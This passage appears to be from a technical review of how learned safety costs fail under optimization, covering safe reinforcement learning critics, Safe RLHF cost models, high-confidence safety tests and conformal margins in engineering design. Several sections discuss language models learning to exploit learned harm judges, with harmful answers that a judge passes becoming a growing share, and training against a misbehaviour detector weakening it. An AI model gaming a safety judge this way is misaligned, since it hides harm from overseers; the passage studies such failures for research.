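The method of Gao and colleagues, MICE, raises the estimated cost near places where something has already gone wrong. It stores recent states in which the agent incurred a cost. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar stored states and computes an extra cost

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th stored state and $\xi$ is 0.001. If all ten distances are zero, the extra cost is 3.16. If they are all 0.1, it is 0.95, and at 1 it is only 0.10. The program then rescales this number and adds it, with a weight, to the observed cost in the critic's target.

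The weight rises when the critic's prediction is below the cost measured in recent episodes and falls when the prediction is above it. In tests on eight simulated tasks, MICE brought the estimation error close to zero and reduced violations, with reward similar to or higher than that of other methods.

MICE can identify a state as unsafe only if a similar unsafe state is already in its memory. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records where accidents are too expensive, as in self-driving cars. The weight on MICE's correction shrinks towards zero during training so that the critic can converge to the true cost, which means that errors that appear late get little correction. Searching the memory also takes time in proportion to the number of stored states.

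### Predicting the range of possible costs

An average cost can be hard to learn when serious costs are rare. If 5% of trips cost 40 and the rest cost nothing, the average is 2, but most batches of ten trips contain no cost at all. Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, uses critics that predict a range of possible costs. On tasks with frequent costs, it pools the predictions of five critics and discards the lowest few. On navigation tasks, where discarding predictions could slow learning, it uses a bound based on the worst half of the predicted outcomes. In the trip example, the average of the worst half is 4.

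On five navigation tasks, COX-Q's estimation error approached zero during training, while the other off-policy methods' estimates were too cautious or unstable. Li and colleagues then tested COX-Q on simulated driving. The table shows the number of collisions in 2,000 test drives and the number of times the car crashed or left the road while collecting training data.

| Scenario and measure | SAC-Lag | CAL | COX-Q |
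|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, test collisions | 194 | 186 | 99 |
| Intersection, test collisions | 33 | 23 | 12 |
| T-junction, test collisions | 55 | 36 | 21 |
| Overtaking, training events | 1,570 | 1,544 | 1,665 |
| Intersection, training events | 1,755 | 739 | 1,123 |
| T-junction, training events | 1,965 | 1,675 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had the fewest collisions of the three in testing but more unsafe events in training than CAL, because it explores more aggressively. Each method had only one training run per scenario, and CAL used fewer updates than its designers recommend, so the exact differences are uncertain. Another cautious method had 97 collisions when overtaking, but failed to finish in time in 887 of the 2,000 drives.

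None of the methods came close to the limit. Each accident counted as 10, so the limit of 0.01 allowed one accident in 1,000 drives. COX-Q's best result, at the intersection, was 12 collisions and two drives that ended off the road, or seven accidents per 1,000 drives.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a way to reduce accidents during training. The agent has a safe but unambitious policy from the start, and switches to it before the cost budget runs out. Suppose the budget is 8, the agent has accumulated a cost of 5, and a cautious estimate of the cost of finishing with the safe policy is 4. The total is 9, so the agent switches. Because the safe policy is fixed, training cannot change it to exploit errors in the critic's cost estimate, but training can still lead the agent into states where the estimate is poor.

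### Learning safety from records alone

Errors are harder to correct in offline safe reinforcement learning, because the agent never experiences the consequences of an action whose danger it underestimated. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) explains that a search for the least dangerous of all possible actions includes actions missing from the data and leads the agent to underestimate danger. Its method trains the critics separately from the policy. The stated reason is to avoid unstable training, but the separation also prevents policy changes from lowering the critics' targets.

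Other offline methods raise the cost estimates on purpose. *LexiSafe* (2026) penalises underestimates more than overestimates when it fits the critic. If half the recorded costs are 0, half are 10, and underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, the best fit is 9 instead of 5. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) generates unsafe and unfamiliar actions and trains the critics to predict a higher cost and a lower reward for them.

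In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) raise the predicted cost of the actions the policy prefers, much as Conservative Q-Learning lowers their predicted reward. They also add an upper confidence bound and keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The table compares their method, DRCORL, with four others on robots that must stay below a speed limit. It shows cost relative to the limit, so a value above 1 is a violation.

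| Robot | Imitation | BCQ-Lag | BEAR-Lag | CPQ | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4.36 | 8.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 19.04 | 63.94 | 104.45 | 14.70 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 12.14 | 14.92 | 124.05 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Walker2d | 5.38 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

Imitating the records broke the limit on all four robots without using any cost estimate, because the records contain unsafe behaviour. A violation by an offline method is therefore weak evidence of a faulty critic. The result for BEAR-Lag, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, is stronger evidence. Its cost on Hopper was ten times that of imitation, so optimization made the behaviour much worse than the data, as one would expect if the critic underestimated the cost of the actions that optimization favoured. But Guo and colleagues do not report the critics' errors, so this explanation is a guess.

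CPQ, which treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, kept three of the four robots within the limit but earned less reward. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest rewards in the data, it scored −1.01 on Ant and 0.08 on Walker2d, while DRCORL scored 0.88 and 0.74. DRCORL's success can't be credited to its cautious critic alone, because its other components may also have contributed.

### Selection or slow learning?

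Wu et al. and Gao et al. both attribute the underestimates to selection, because the lowest of many noisy cost estimates is usually too low. Selection can cause underestimates, but so can a slow critic.

A critic that only lagged behind the policy would predict too little cost while the true cost was rising and too much while it was falling. Gao and colleagues found consistent underestimates, which do not fit this pattern well. Rare costs are a better alternative explanation. If a robot collides once in 2,000 steps, a critic whose predictions start near zero will at first underestimate the cost of almost every action, whether or not the policy prefers that action.

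In Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, the critics underestimated costs early in training, when the agents also broke their limits. COX-Q's error then faded even though optimization continued. Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle on such tasks is biased cost estimation, caused by rare costs, rather than the way agents explore.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues raised the number of training updates per step of experience from 1 to 10 and then to 20. The methods they compared with CAL earned more reward but did not keep to their limits any better. This seems to be evidence against the idea that their critics merely needed more training. But extra updates normally train the policy as well as the critic, so the policy may have changed just as fast as the critic caught up. Extra updates for the critic alone would be a better test.

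Gao and colleagues also replaced MICE's memory with a fixed amount added to the estimated cost. Adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. If the critic's estimates had been too low by the same amount everywhere, adding more should have reduced violations, so the error probably varied between states. Selection for underestimated costs would produce this variation, but so would a critic that was more accurate in some states than in others.

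All three groups measured the error only for actions that the policy chose. In a simulator, they could return to the same states, try other actions with similar predicted rewards, and check whether the critic underestimates the cost of those actions less than it does for the chosen ones. Selection should also make this difference grow with $\lambda$, since a policy trained with $\lambda=0$ ignores predicted cost.

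## Do learned safety costs hold up in language-model training?

Learned safety costs have held up fairly well in the few studies that checked them against independent judges. Training against them made language models less harmful according to those judges as well as the cost model. But the cost model misses a growing share of the remaining harm, and the strongest guarantee for such training covers the cost model's predictions rather than actual harm.

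### From labels to a limit

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built the constraint in *Safe RLHF* from human labels because no formula can determine whether an answer is harmful in the way a program can count a robot's collisions. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They also ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A thorough answer to a question about committing a crime could rank high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness.

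The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF. The harmlessness data train a cost model $C$, which scores a finished answer, whereas a robot's cost critic predicts future costs. If people judged answer $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The ranking term pushes the score of the more harmful answer above that of the other answer. The two label terms push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so zero marks the boundary between harmful and safe. A score of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the answer is harmful.

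Ideally every answer would score below zero. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average score instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The average can meet the limit even when some answers are harmful. If 95 harmless answers score −4 and five harmful ones score +10, the average is −3.3.

A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of the cost. The program keeps a moving average $\widehat{C}$ of the cost model's scores and compares it with the limit $d$:

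$$\ln\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda\,(\widehat{C}-d)$$

With $\lambda=1$ and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.04, an average predicted cost 2 above the limit raises $\lambda$ to 1.08. As with robots, if the predicted costs are too low, $\lambda$ can fall when it should rise.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, for three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its answers to the evaluation prompts harmful before training and 2.45% afterwards. They also rated the final model more helpful.

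### Predicted cost and actual harm

The program controls only the average predicted cost on its training prompts. Predicted cost may be higher on new prompts, because the policy can learn behavior that lowers it only on the training prompts. A test on held-out prompts would reveal this difference, but not the difference between predicted cost and actual harm, because the same cost model scores both sets of prompts.

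It is easy to mistake a fall in predicted cost for a fall in actual harm. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of labelled answers, compares the scores that a fixed cost model gave Alpaca-7B's answers before and after Safe RLHF training. The scores fell, which shows only that predicted cost fell, but the paper concludes that the answers became more harmless. The human labels collected by Dai and colleagues are much better evidence of a fall in actual harm.

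Even human labels are an imperfect measure. The crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time.

### Why fresh labels matter

Like any learned function, a cost model can fail on answers unlike its training data, and training the policy moves its answers away from the ones that people labelled. Labelling the current policy's answers helps, because any harmful answers that the cost model underrates then enter its training data with the correct label.

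*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problem for reward models and notes that retraining one after every policy update would take too much computation. Safe RLHF fits a new cost model once per round, after the latest language model writes new answers and people label them. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that made the current language model give harmful answers and added them to the data.

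The cost model classified 95.62% of test answers correctly in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. The test data changed each time, so the drop does not mean the cost model got worse. The first round had probably removed much of the obvious harm, and the new prompts were chosen to be difficult. Scoring the second round's answers with the first round's cost model would show more directly how much accuracy an old model loses on newer answers.

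Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the benefit of repeated rounds of RLHF. They studied reward models rather than cost models, but a reward that is too high has the same effect as a cost that is too low. They used a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the true reward. The policy and the learned reward models were much smaller.

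In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. The gap between learned and true reward narrowed, mostly in the first three rounds, but a small gap remained after the fourth. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest.

Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from an earlier round had trouble recovering if the earlier policy had exploited the reward model. Safe RLHF continues from the previous round's model and makes it the new reference policy, so its KL penalty no longer pulls the policy back towards the original model.

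### The Seldonian safety test

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a way to stop an algorithm from returning a solution that only appears to meet its limit. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure of bad behaviour $g$, for which zero or less is acceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$, such as 0.05. The algorithm $a$, given data $D$, must then satisfy

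$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a single candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test. It then uses the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on $g$ for that candidate. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The test protects against the optimizer's curse because the candidate was chosen without the held-out data, as long as nobody reuses those data to choose another. In the earlier engineer example, a design that passed because of fresh noise would pass a second measurement only 2.3% of the time, while one that passed because of persistent error would pass again.

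Thomas and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, for whom a policy calculated the insulin dose before each meal. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials. The test in these trials could use the simulated patients' recorded blood sugar, whereas for a language model it has to use a cost model's scores for the answers.

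### High-confidence constraints for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian method to Safe RLHF. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, trains a model under a deliberately strict version of the cost limit, so that the model is likely to pass the later test. The model then answers $m$ held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the program computes the bound

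$$U=\bar{C}+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average score and $s$ the standard deviation. For $\delta=0.1$ and a large $m$, $t$ is about 1.28. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the margin is 0.10. If the limit is 0, a model with an average of −0.2 passes and one with an average of −0.05 does not.

HC-RLHF guarantees a probability of at most $\delta$ that it returns a model whose average predicted cost exceeds the limit on new prompts from the same source as the test prompts. The guarantee doesn't cover actual harm, because an answer that the cost model wrongly scores as safe also gets a low score in the test. Since the guarantee applies only to the average, some answers may score far above the limit.

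The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, not to each model that passes. If training always produced models just over the limit, about 10% would pass the test, and all of those returned would be over the limit. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that prompts stay the same after release, but acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. Their test relies on averages being roughly normally distributed, which makes it what Thomas and colleagues call "quasi-Seldonian".

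Another weakness is that an average cost below zero need not mean that people would call the answers safe. HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from rankings, without the safe and harmful labels that Dai and colleagues used. Rankings depend only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score would fit them equally well but could turn a pass into a failure.

In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4% of the time. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials show that the strict training worked and leave untested whether the safety test catches bad models. The results were also evaluated with the same cost model.

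Chittepu and colleagues used an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, to compare HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts. For models based on Llama3.2-3B, it judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46% of the time and more harmful 29% of the time. This modestly supports the method, but the comparison does not measure how often the answers were harmful.

Later work changes the constraint or the training method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of predicted costs instead of the average. This could prevent many good answers from masking a few very bad ones, but only if the cost model assigns high costs to the bad ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate one already trained by somebody else.

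### What independent judges find

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) compared cost models with human experts after training. The comparison used two language models, one trained with Safe RLHF and one with the paper's own method, CS-RLHF. Each answered 1,000 prompts. Both methods' cost models scored the answers, and experts reviewed them.

| Answers by | Cost model | Passed as safe | Of these, unsafe according to experts |
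|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 72 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 |

Each cost model passed fewer harmful answers from the policy trained against it than from the other policy. Strong exploitation should have had the opposite effect. However, harmful answers made up a slightly larger share of the answers that the Safe RLHF cost model passed from its own policy (8.5%) than from the other policy (5.7%). The counts are small and the two policies differ in other ways, so these results are only weak evidence against exploitation.

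Most of the Safe RLHF cost model's errors were false alarms. It rejected at least 628 of Safe RLHF's answers that the experts considered safe. In one of these answers, the language model declined to help someone get information from government databases and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues think the cost model reacts to such words rather than to meaning, which would also let harmful answers pass if they avoided those words.

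They also blame the rankings for the false alarms. Five answers to a prompt give five labels but ten comparisons, and the comparisons can push the score of the least safe of several safe answers above zero. Still, the number of false alarms is surprising, because Dai and colleagues found that most of their final model's answers scored below zero. Harder prompts or a different use of the scores may explain part of the difference.

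In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on harmful prompts and rewarded answers that Jev, a commercial judge, rated safe. Jev returns the probability that an answer is harmful. A second judge, Qwen3Guard, scored all 76,800 answers from each run but did not influence training. The researchers then counted cases of "passed harm", answers that Qwen3Guard rated harmful but Jev rated safe with at least 93% confidence.

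When the reward was one minus the probability of harm that Jev assigned, harmful answers that Jev passed became rarer in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically clear in seven. But in most runs, these answers made up a growing share of the harmful answers that remained. For example, if harmful answers fall from 200 to 40 per thousand and those that Jev passes fall from 20 to 12, the model has become safer, but Jev now misses 30% of harmful answers instead of 10%. Similarly, training against a penalty from a misbehaviour detector can make the detector less useful.

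The result depended on the form of the reward. When Lee and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, passed harm became more common in both runs, as one would expect from exploitation. This may be because the reward no longer favours the safest answer once all the answers to a prompt pass.

Other judges may miss the same harm. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Llama-Guard-3, another judge, missed 15 of those 30, when only about three shared misses would be expected if the judges' errors were independent. Agreement between judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained with Qwen3Guard improved on 8 of 11 measures scored by WildGuard, a different judge.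 Shared errors could explain some of these gains, but probably not all of them, because the paper's method also improved results on four benchmarks with predefined labels.

Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 answers from the last 50 training steps. Of the answers that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, the labelers found 13.3% harmful, so Qwen3Guard had greatly overstated this kind of harm. Language models used as judges, including some of the most capable, caught at most one of the ten answers that Jev had confidently passed and people found harmful. The human labels cover only the end of training, so the evidence that harm among the answers Jev passed fell during training comes from other models' verdicts.

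## Does a margin that covers typical inputs cover the one the optimizer picks?

A safety margin that covers typical inputs often fails to cover the one the optimizer picks. In the most direct experiments, a margin meant to cover 90% of inputs covered 90% of random ones but as few as 17% of the solutions the optimizer returned. These experiments come from engineering design, where a simulator can compute the true value of the estimated term for any solution. The estimate's error is therefore easier to measure there than for language models, whose harm only people or other models can judge.

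### Optimizing with a surrogate constraint

Suppose an engineer wants the cheapest set of pipes that keeps the water pressure high enough at every junction of a city's network. A hydraulic simulator can calculate the pressures for any design, but it is too slow to run on every design an optimizer tries. So she simulates a sample of designs and fits a fast model, called a surrogate constraint, to the results. The optimizer then looks for the cheapest design whose predicted pressures are high enough. The engineer can reuse the surrogate whenever prices change.

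The true constraint is $h(x)\le 0$ and the surrogate constraint is $\hat h(x)\le 0$, so the estimate gap is $h(x)-\hat h(x)$. The optimizer tends to return a design at the limit of what the surrogate allows, because a design with pressure to spare could usually be made cheaper.

The surrogate's error can be very large at the point the optimizer picks. In *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026) fitted a polynomial to 100 noisy values of a known constraint function and minimised a variable whose true minimum is 0. The solver returned −11,614, at a point where the true constraint function, which should be at most 0, was about 32,293.

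### How split conformal prediction sets a margin

A common remedy is to add a margin $\hat q$ and require $\hat h(x)+\hat q\le 0$. Split conformal prediction is a way to choose the margin from data that the surrogate has not seen. Suppose the engineer simulates 99 new random designs, computes the gap for each and sorts the gaps. For 90% coverage, she uses the 90th smallest gap as the margin. If she then draws one more random design, its gap is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the gaps, so it is no larger than the margin 90% of the time. In general, with $m$ designs and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the margin is the $k$-th smallest gap, where

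$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$$

This works no matter how inaccurate the surrogate is, but only for designs drawn in the same way as the 99. The optimizer's design isn't drawn that way, because it is chosen as the cheapest of all those that pass.

### A counterexample on the unit square

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the coverage is exactly right but the returned decisions can still break the limit any share of the time. A design is two numbers, $u$ and $v$, each between 0 and 1. The true constraint is $u+v\le 1$. The surrogate ignores $u$ and requires only $v\le 1$, so the gap between them is $u$. Among random designs, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the margin for 90% coverage is about 0.9. With this margin, the surrogate accepts any design with $v\le 0.1$, whatever its $u$.

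The optimizer minimises $\beta u-v$, where $\beta$ differs from one problem to the next. It always sets $v$ to 0.1 because a larger $v$ is better. If $\beta$ is positive, it sets $u$ to 0 and the design easily meets the true limit. If $\beta$ is negative, it sets $u$ to 1, so $u+v$ is 1.1, which exceeds the limit by 0.1. The share of returned decisions that break the limit therefore equals the share of problems with a negative $\beta$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Raising the coverage to 99% shrinks each violation from 0.1 to 0.01 but doesn't make violations rarer.

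The surrogate's error can itself lead the optimizer to a design where that error is large. Suppose $\beta$ is −0.5. Under the true constraint, each unit of $u$ uses up a unit of $v$, which is worth twice as much as a unit of $u$, so the best design has $u=0$ and a gap of 0. Under the surrogate, $u$ uses up no $v$, so the optimizer raises $u$ until the gap is 1.

Thind and colleagues show that the best fit using $v$ alone, which is right on average, leads to the same result, so the surrogate doesn't have to be too lenient everywhere. The example proves only that coverage at random inputs guarantees nothing about returned decisions. It doesn't show how often coverage differs between the two in practice, and the share of violations could also be lower than 10%.

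### Why reweighting the calibration data fails

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a remedy for a similar problem in protein design. A biologist measures some proteins, trains a model on them and uses the model to propose better ones. The proposed proteins therefore depend on the measured data through the model, while the relation between a protein and its properties stays the same. The paper calls this feedback covariate shift.

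Their solution resembles the correction for text from an outdated policy. It weights the model's error on each measured protein by how likely the design procedure is to propose that protein, relative to the original sampling. In their experiments, the procedure picks proteins at random, with higher probability for those with high predictions. The original sampling could have produced any of these proteins, so the weights always exist.

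An optimizer usually breaks this condition. In the example on the unit square, every returned decision lies on the line $v=0.1$. A line has no area, so a random design has zero probability of landing on it. There are no calibration points on the line to reweight, and the ratio of probabilities does not exist. Thind and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the gaps have a continuous distribution and some share of the returned decisions lies on the boundary of the surrogate constraint. In one of their experiments, that share was 64% on one simulator and 70% on another.

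The engineer could restore the weights by having the optimizer choose at random among good designs. But Fannjiang and colleagues note that the range of plausible outcomes tends to be wider for designs farther from the training data, so the safe designs might be much more expensive.

### Violations on three simulators

Thind and colleagues tested the standard margin on simulators of a methane reactor, the Williams–Otto chemical plant and Hanoi's water network. For each simulator, they ran the test five times with 200 objectives, each a different set of weights on the design variables. They checked every returned decision with the simulator.

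| Simulator | True limit | Violations without margin | Violations with margin | Random inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | benzene output of at least 50 | 48.8% | 48.5% | 91% |
| Williams–Otto plant | product flow of at least 0.64 | 36.6% | 35.2% | 91% |
| Hanoi network | pressure head of at least 30 m | 50.7% | 48.5% | 91% |

The margin had its nominal coverage at random inputs but almost no effect on violations. In 6 of the 15 runs, violations were slightly more common with the margin than without it.

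Two features of the test may make these results look worse than they would in a typical application. The researchers fitted the surrogates to overestimate the cost at most points, so a tiny margin was enough for 90% coverage, and in two runs the margin was slightly negative. They also drew their objectives from five families, two of which steer the optimizer towards calibration points where the surrogate underestimates the cost.

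### Random points equally close to the boundary

A separate experiment avoids both problems. It used random objectives that were not aimed at the surrogate's errors, and it tested two surrogates, an ordinary neural network and a formula found by a language model. Some runs used a constant margin, while others scaled the margin with a second network's estimate of the local error.

The surrogate might be equally inaccurate for every design near the boundary, in which case the margin would cover random designs there no better than the returned decisions. To check, Thind and colleagues drew random designs about as close to the boundary as the returned decisions. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points lower the coverage was at the returned decisions than at these random designs.

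| Simulator and surrogate | Margin | Random inputs | Boundary points | Drop at returned decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane, formula | constant | 91% | 88–92% | 21–35 |
| Methane, network | constant | 96–99% | 86–99% | 33–70 |
| Methane, network | scaled | 96–99% | 79–93% | 33–70 |
| Methane, formula | scaled | 98–99% | 99–100% | 0–19 |
| Williams–Otto, formula | constant | 90% | 99–100% | 22–26 |
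| Williams–Otto, network | constant | 90–94% | 99–100% | 12–46 |

In 26 of the 30 runs, the margin covered less than 90% of the decisions the optimizer returned. On the Williams–Otto plant, the margin covered boundary points better than ordinary random inputs, so closeness to the boundary cannot explain the loss of coverage on that plant. The other four runs were among the five that used the formula with a scaled margin, and in each of the four the margin covered at least 94% of returned decisions. In three of those five runs, the researchers found no comparable boundary points.

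They also weakened the optimizer's pull towards the boundary by adding a penalty for distance from a fixed point well inside the true limit. They raised the penalty's weight in steps from 0 to 1,000. The surrogate and the margin stayed the same, but coverage at returned decisions rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. The loss of coverage therefore depended on where the objective drove the optimizer.

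Together, these controls are good evidence of selection under the test for exploitation described earlier, but they don't fully rule out another explanation. An optimizer with a linear objective often pushes several variables to the ends of their allowed ranges, where few random boundary points lie. If the surrogate is inaccurate for all such extreme designs, that accounts for part of the drop. A stricter control would compare returned decisions with random designs that are equally extreme and equally close to the boundary.

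With the coverage level raised from 90% to 99% on the methane reactor, the constant margin covered every decision returned with the formula, but their objective values were 20% to 26% worse. With the neural network, coverage at returned decisions was still only 76% to 96%.

### The guarantee behind C-MICL

In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) proposed using conformal margins inside the optimization. Their method, C-MICL, uses the scaled margin, which comes from earlier work on conformal prediction. For the methane reactor, it accepts a design only if the predicted output minus the margin is at least 50. They prove that an accepted design meets the true limit with probability at least $1-\alpha$, assuming conditional independence. This assumption requires that, among designs that truly meet the limit, the margin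 covers the accepted ones as often as the rest, and that the same holds among designs that truly break it.

Ovalle and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in their setting but acknowledge that it could fail if the accepted designs lie mostly where coverage is poor. They argue that some such assumption is unavoidable because the calibration data help determine which designs the method accepts.

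However, the assumption is very strong for designs that break the limit. The method accepts a design only if the whole range of plausible outputs is at least 50. If it accepts a design with a true output of 45, that range cannot contain 45. The margin therefore covers none of the accepted designs that break the limit, although it covers at least 90% of all designs that break it. Under the assumption, both can be true only if accepted designs practically never break the limit, which is more than the theorem is meant to prove.

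Ovalle and colleagues tested the assumption by measuring coverage at 1,000 random designs. With a neural network, coverage was 95% among designs that met the limit and 89% among those that broke it. But the counterexample shows that coverage at random designs doesn't guarantee coverage at the design the optimizer picks.

Their stronger evidence is that, with each of four kinds of surrogate, at least 90% of returned decisions met the methane reactor's true limit. Thind and colleagues ran C-MICL on the same reactor with other surrogates and a different solver, and 33% of returned decisions broke the limit. Thind and colleagues also used harder objectives, which may explain part of the difference. But in the experiment with random objectives, the scaled margin with a neural network covered only 17% to 46% of returned decisions, and it is unclear why this is so far from the earlier result.

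### Calibrating on returned decisions

As a remedy, Thind and colleagues propose selected-risk calibration, which tests the margin on the designs that the optimizer returns. The engineer draws random objectives, solves each one and runs the simulator on each result. This test uses the true constraint, so it detects persistent errors in the surrogate, unlike the safety test for language models in the previous section, which relies on a learned cost model.

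The procedure starts with five candidate margins, ranging from one that is constant to one that scales fully with the estimated local error. It adjusts their sizes until the returned decisions have the same average objective value for each candidate, and keeps the candidate with the fewest violations on 300 objectives. It then tests this margin, unchanged, on 300 new objectives and certifies it if at most 19 of the returned decisions break the limit.

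The limit of 19 violations follows from the binomial distribution and the target violation rate of at most 12%. A margin with a rate of exactly 12% would produce 36 violations on average, and 19 or fewer less than 0.125% of the time. The study tested 40 margins, so the probability of certifying any margin that exceeds the target rate is at most 40 × 0.125%, or 5%.

Of the 40 margins, 28 passed certification. The researchers checked 22 of these and 8 of the rejected ones on 200 fresh objectives each. The highest violation rate among the certified margins was 5%, while the rates for the rejected ones ranged from 13% to 20%. Repeating the certification with new objectives changed one of the 40 verdicts. That margin had 18 violations the first time and 28 the second. Its violation rate over all three tests was 7%, so it probably met the target even though it failed the second time.

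For each level of cost, the procedure needs 1,800 simulator runs, which the engineer could have used to train a better surrogate. The certificate also applies only to objectives like those in the test, and anyone who changes the solver, or even its number of starting points, has to certify the margin again. If every margin fails, the engineer has none to use. A target of 12% still allows about one in eight returned decisions to break the limit, which would be far too many for a real water network.

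### Staying close to the data

Another approach is to keep the optimizer where the surrogate has data. In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) illustrate why this is needed by searching for the chemical properties that would give a wine the highest predicted score from critics. The best solution had both high acidity and a high pH, although in real wines more acid means a lower pH.

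A trust region rules out such solutions. One version allows only weighted averages of recorded data points, a set known as their convex hull. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, tested it on food baskets for humanitarian aid, which had to be nutritious, cheap and tasty enough. A simulator gave the true taste score, between 0 and 1. With a linear surrogate, the mean squared error was 0.046 on ordinary test data and 0.256 at the returned decisions. Adding the trust region reduced the error at the returned decisions to 0.042, so almost all of the extra error in this problem came from choosing points outside the region covered by the data.

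A trust region that keeps the optimizer inside the convex hull of the data doesn't remove the surrogate's errors there. In the unit-square example, the convex hull of a large random sample nearly fills the square, so it would exclude very little of the area where the surrogate is wrong. On the methane reactor and the Williams–Otto plant, Thind and colleagues found that between 4.5% and 31.5% of returned decisions broke the limit even inside the convex hull. Even at the setting that worsened the objective least, the trust region worsened it by between 1.03 and 4.77 times as much as C-MICL did.

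Öztekin and colleagues fit a new surrogate near each successive solution and confine the next step to the convex hull of the points used for the fit. On the problem where the single polynomial had failed badly, most of the better local models led to points where the true constraint function was below 1. But the local model with the lowest test error returned an infeasible point that broke the limit by 1.0.

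In a comparison of several methods, Thind and colleagues replaced their simple margins with a correction fitted mainly to the surrogate's errors at returned decisions and near the boundary. The table shows violation rates when every method worsened the objective by about as much as C-MICL. The ensemble, a method from Maragno and colleagues, allows a design only if enough of its surrogates predict that it is feasible. The box keeps each variable within a range of its recorded values.

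| Method | Methane | Williams–Otto | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted to returned decisions | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| C-MICL with the same extra data | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Ensemble | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Box around the data | 28% | 26% | 20% |

Giving C-MICL the same extra data removed most of its disadvantage on methane but hardly any on Hanoi. The fitted correction was not always best. With a quarter of the budget, it had violation rates of 18% to 42% and would have failed certification.

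### Training on the optimizer's violations

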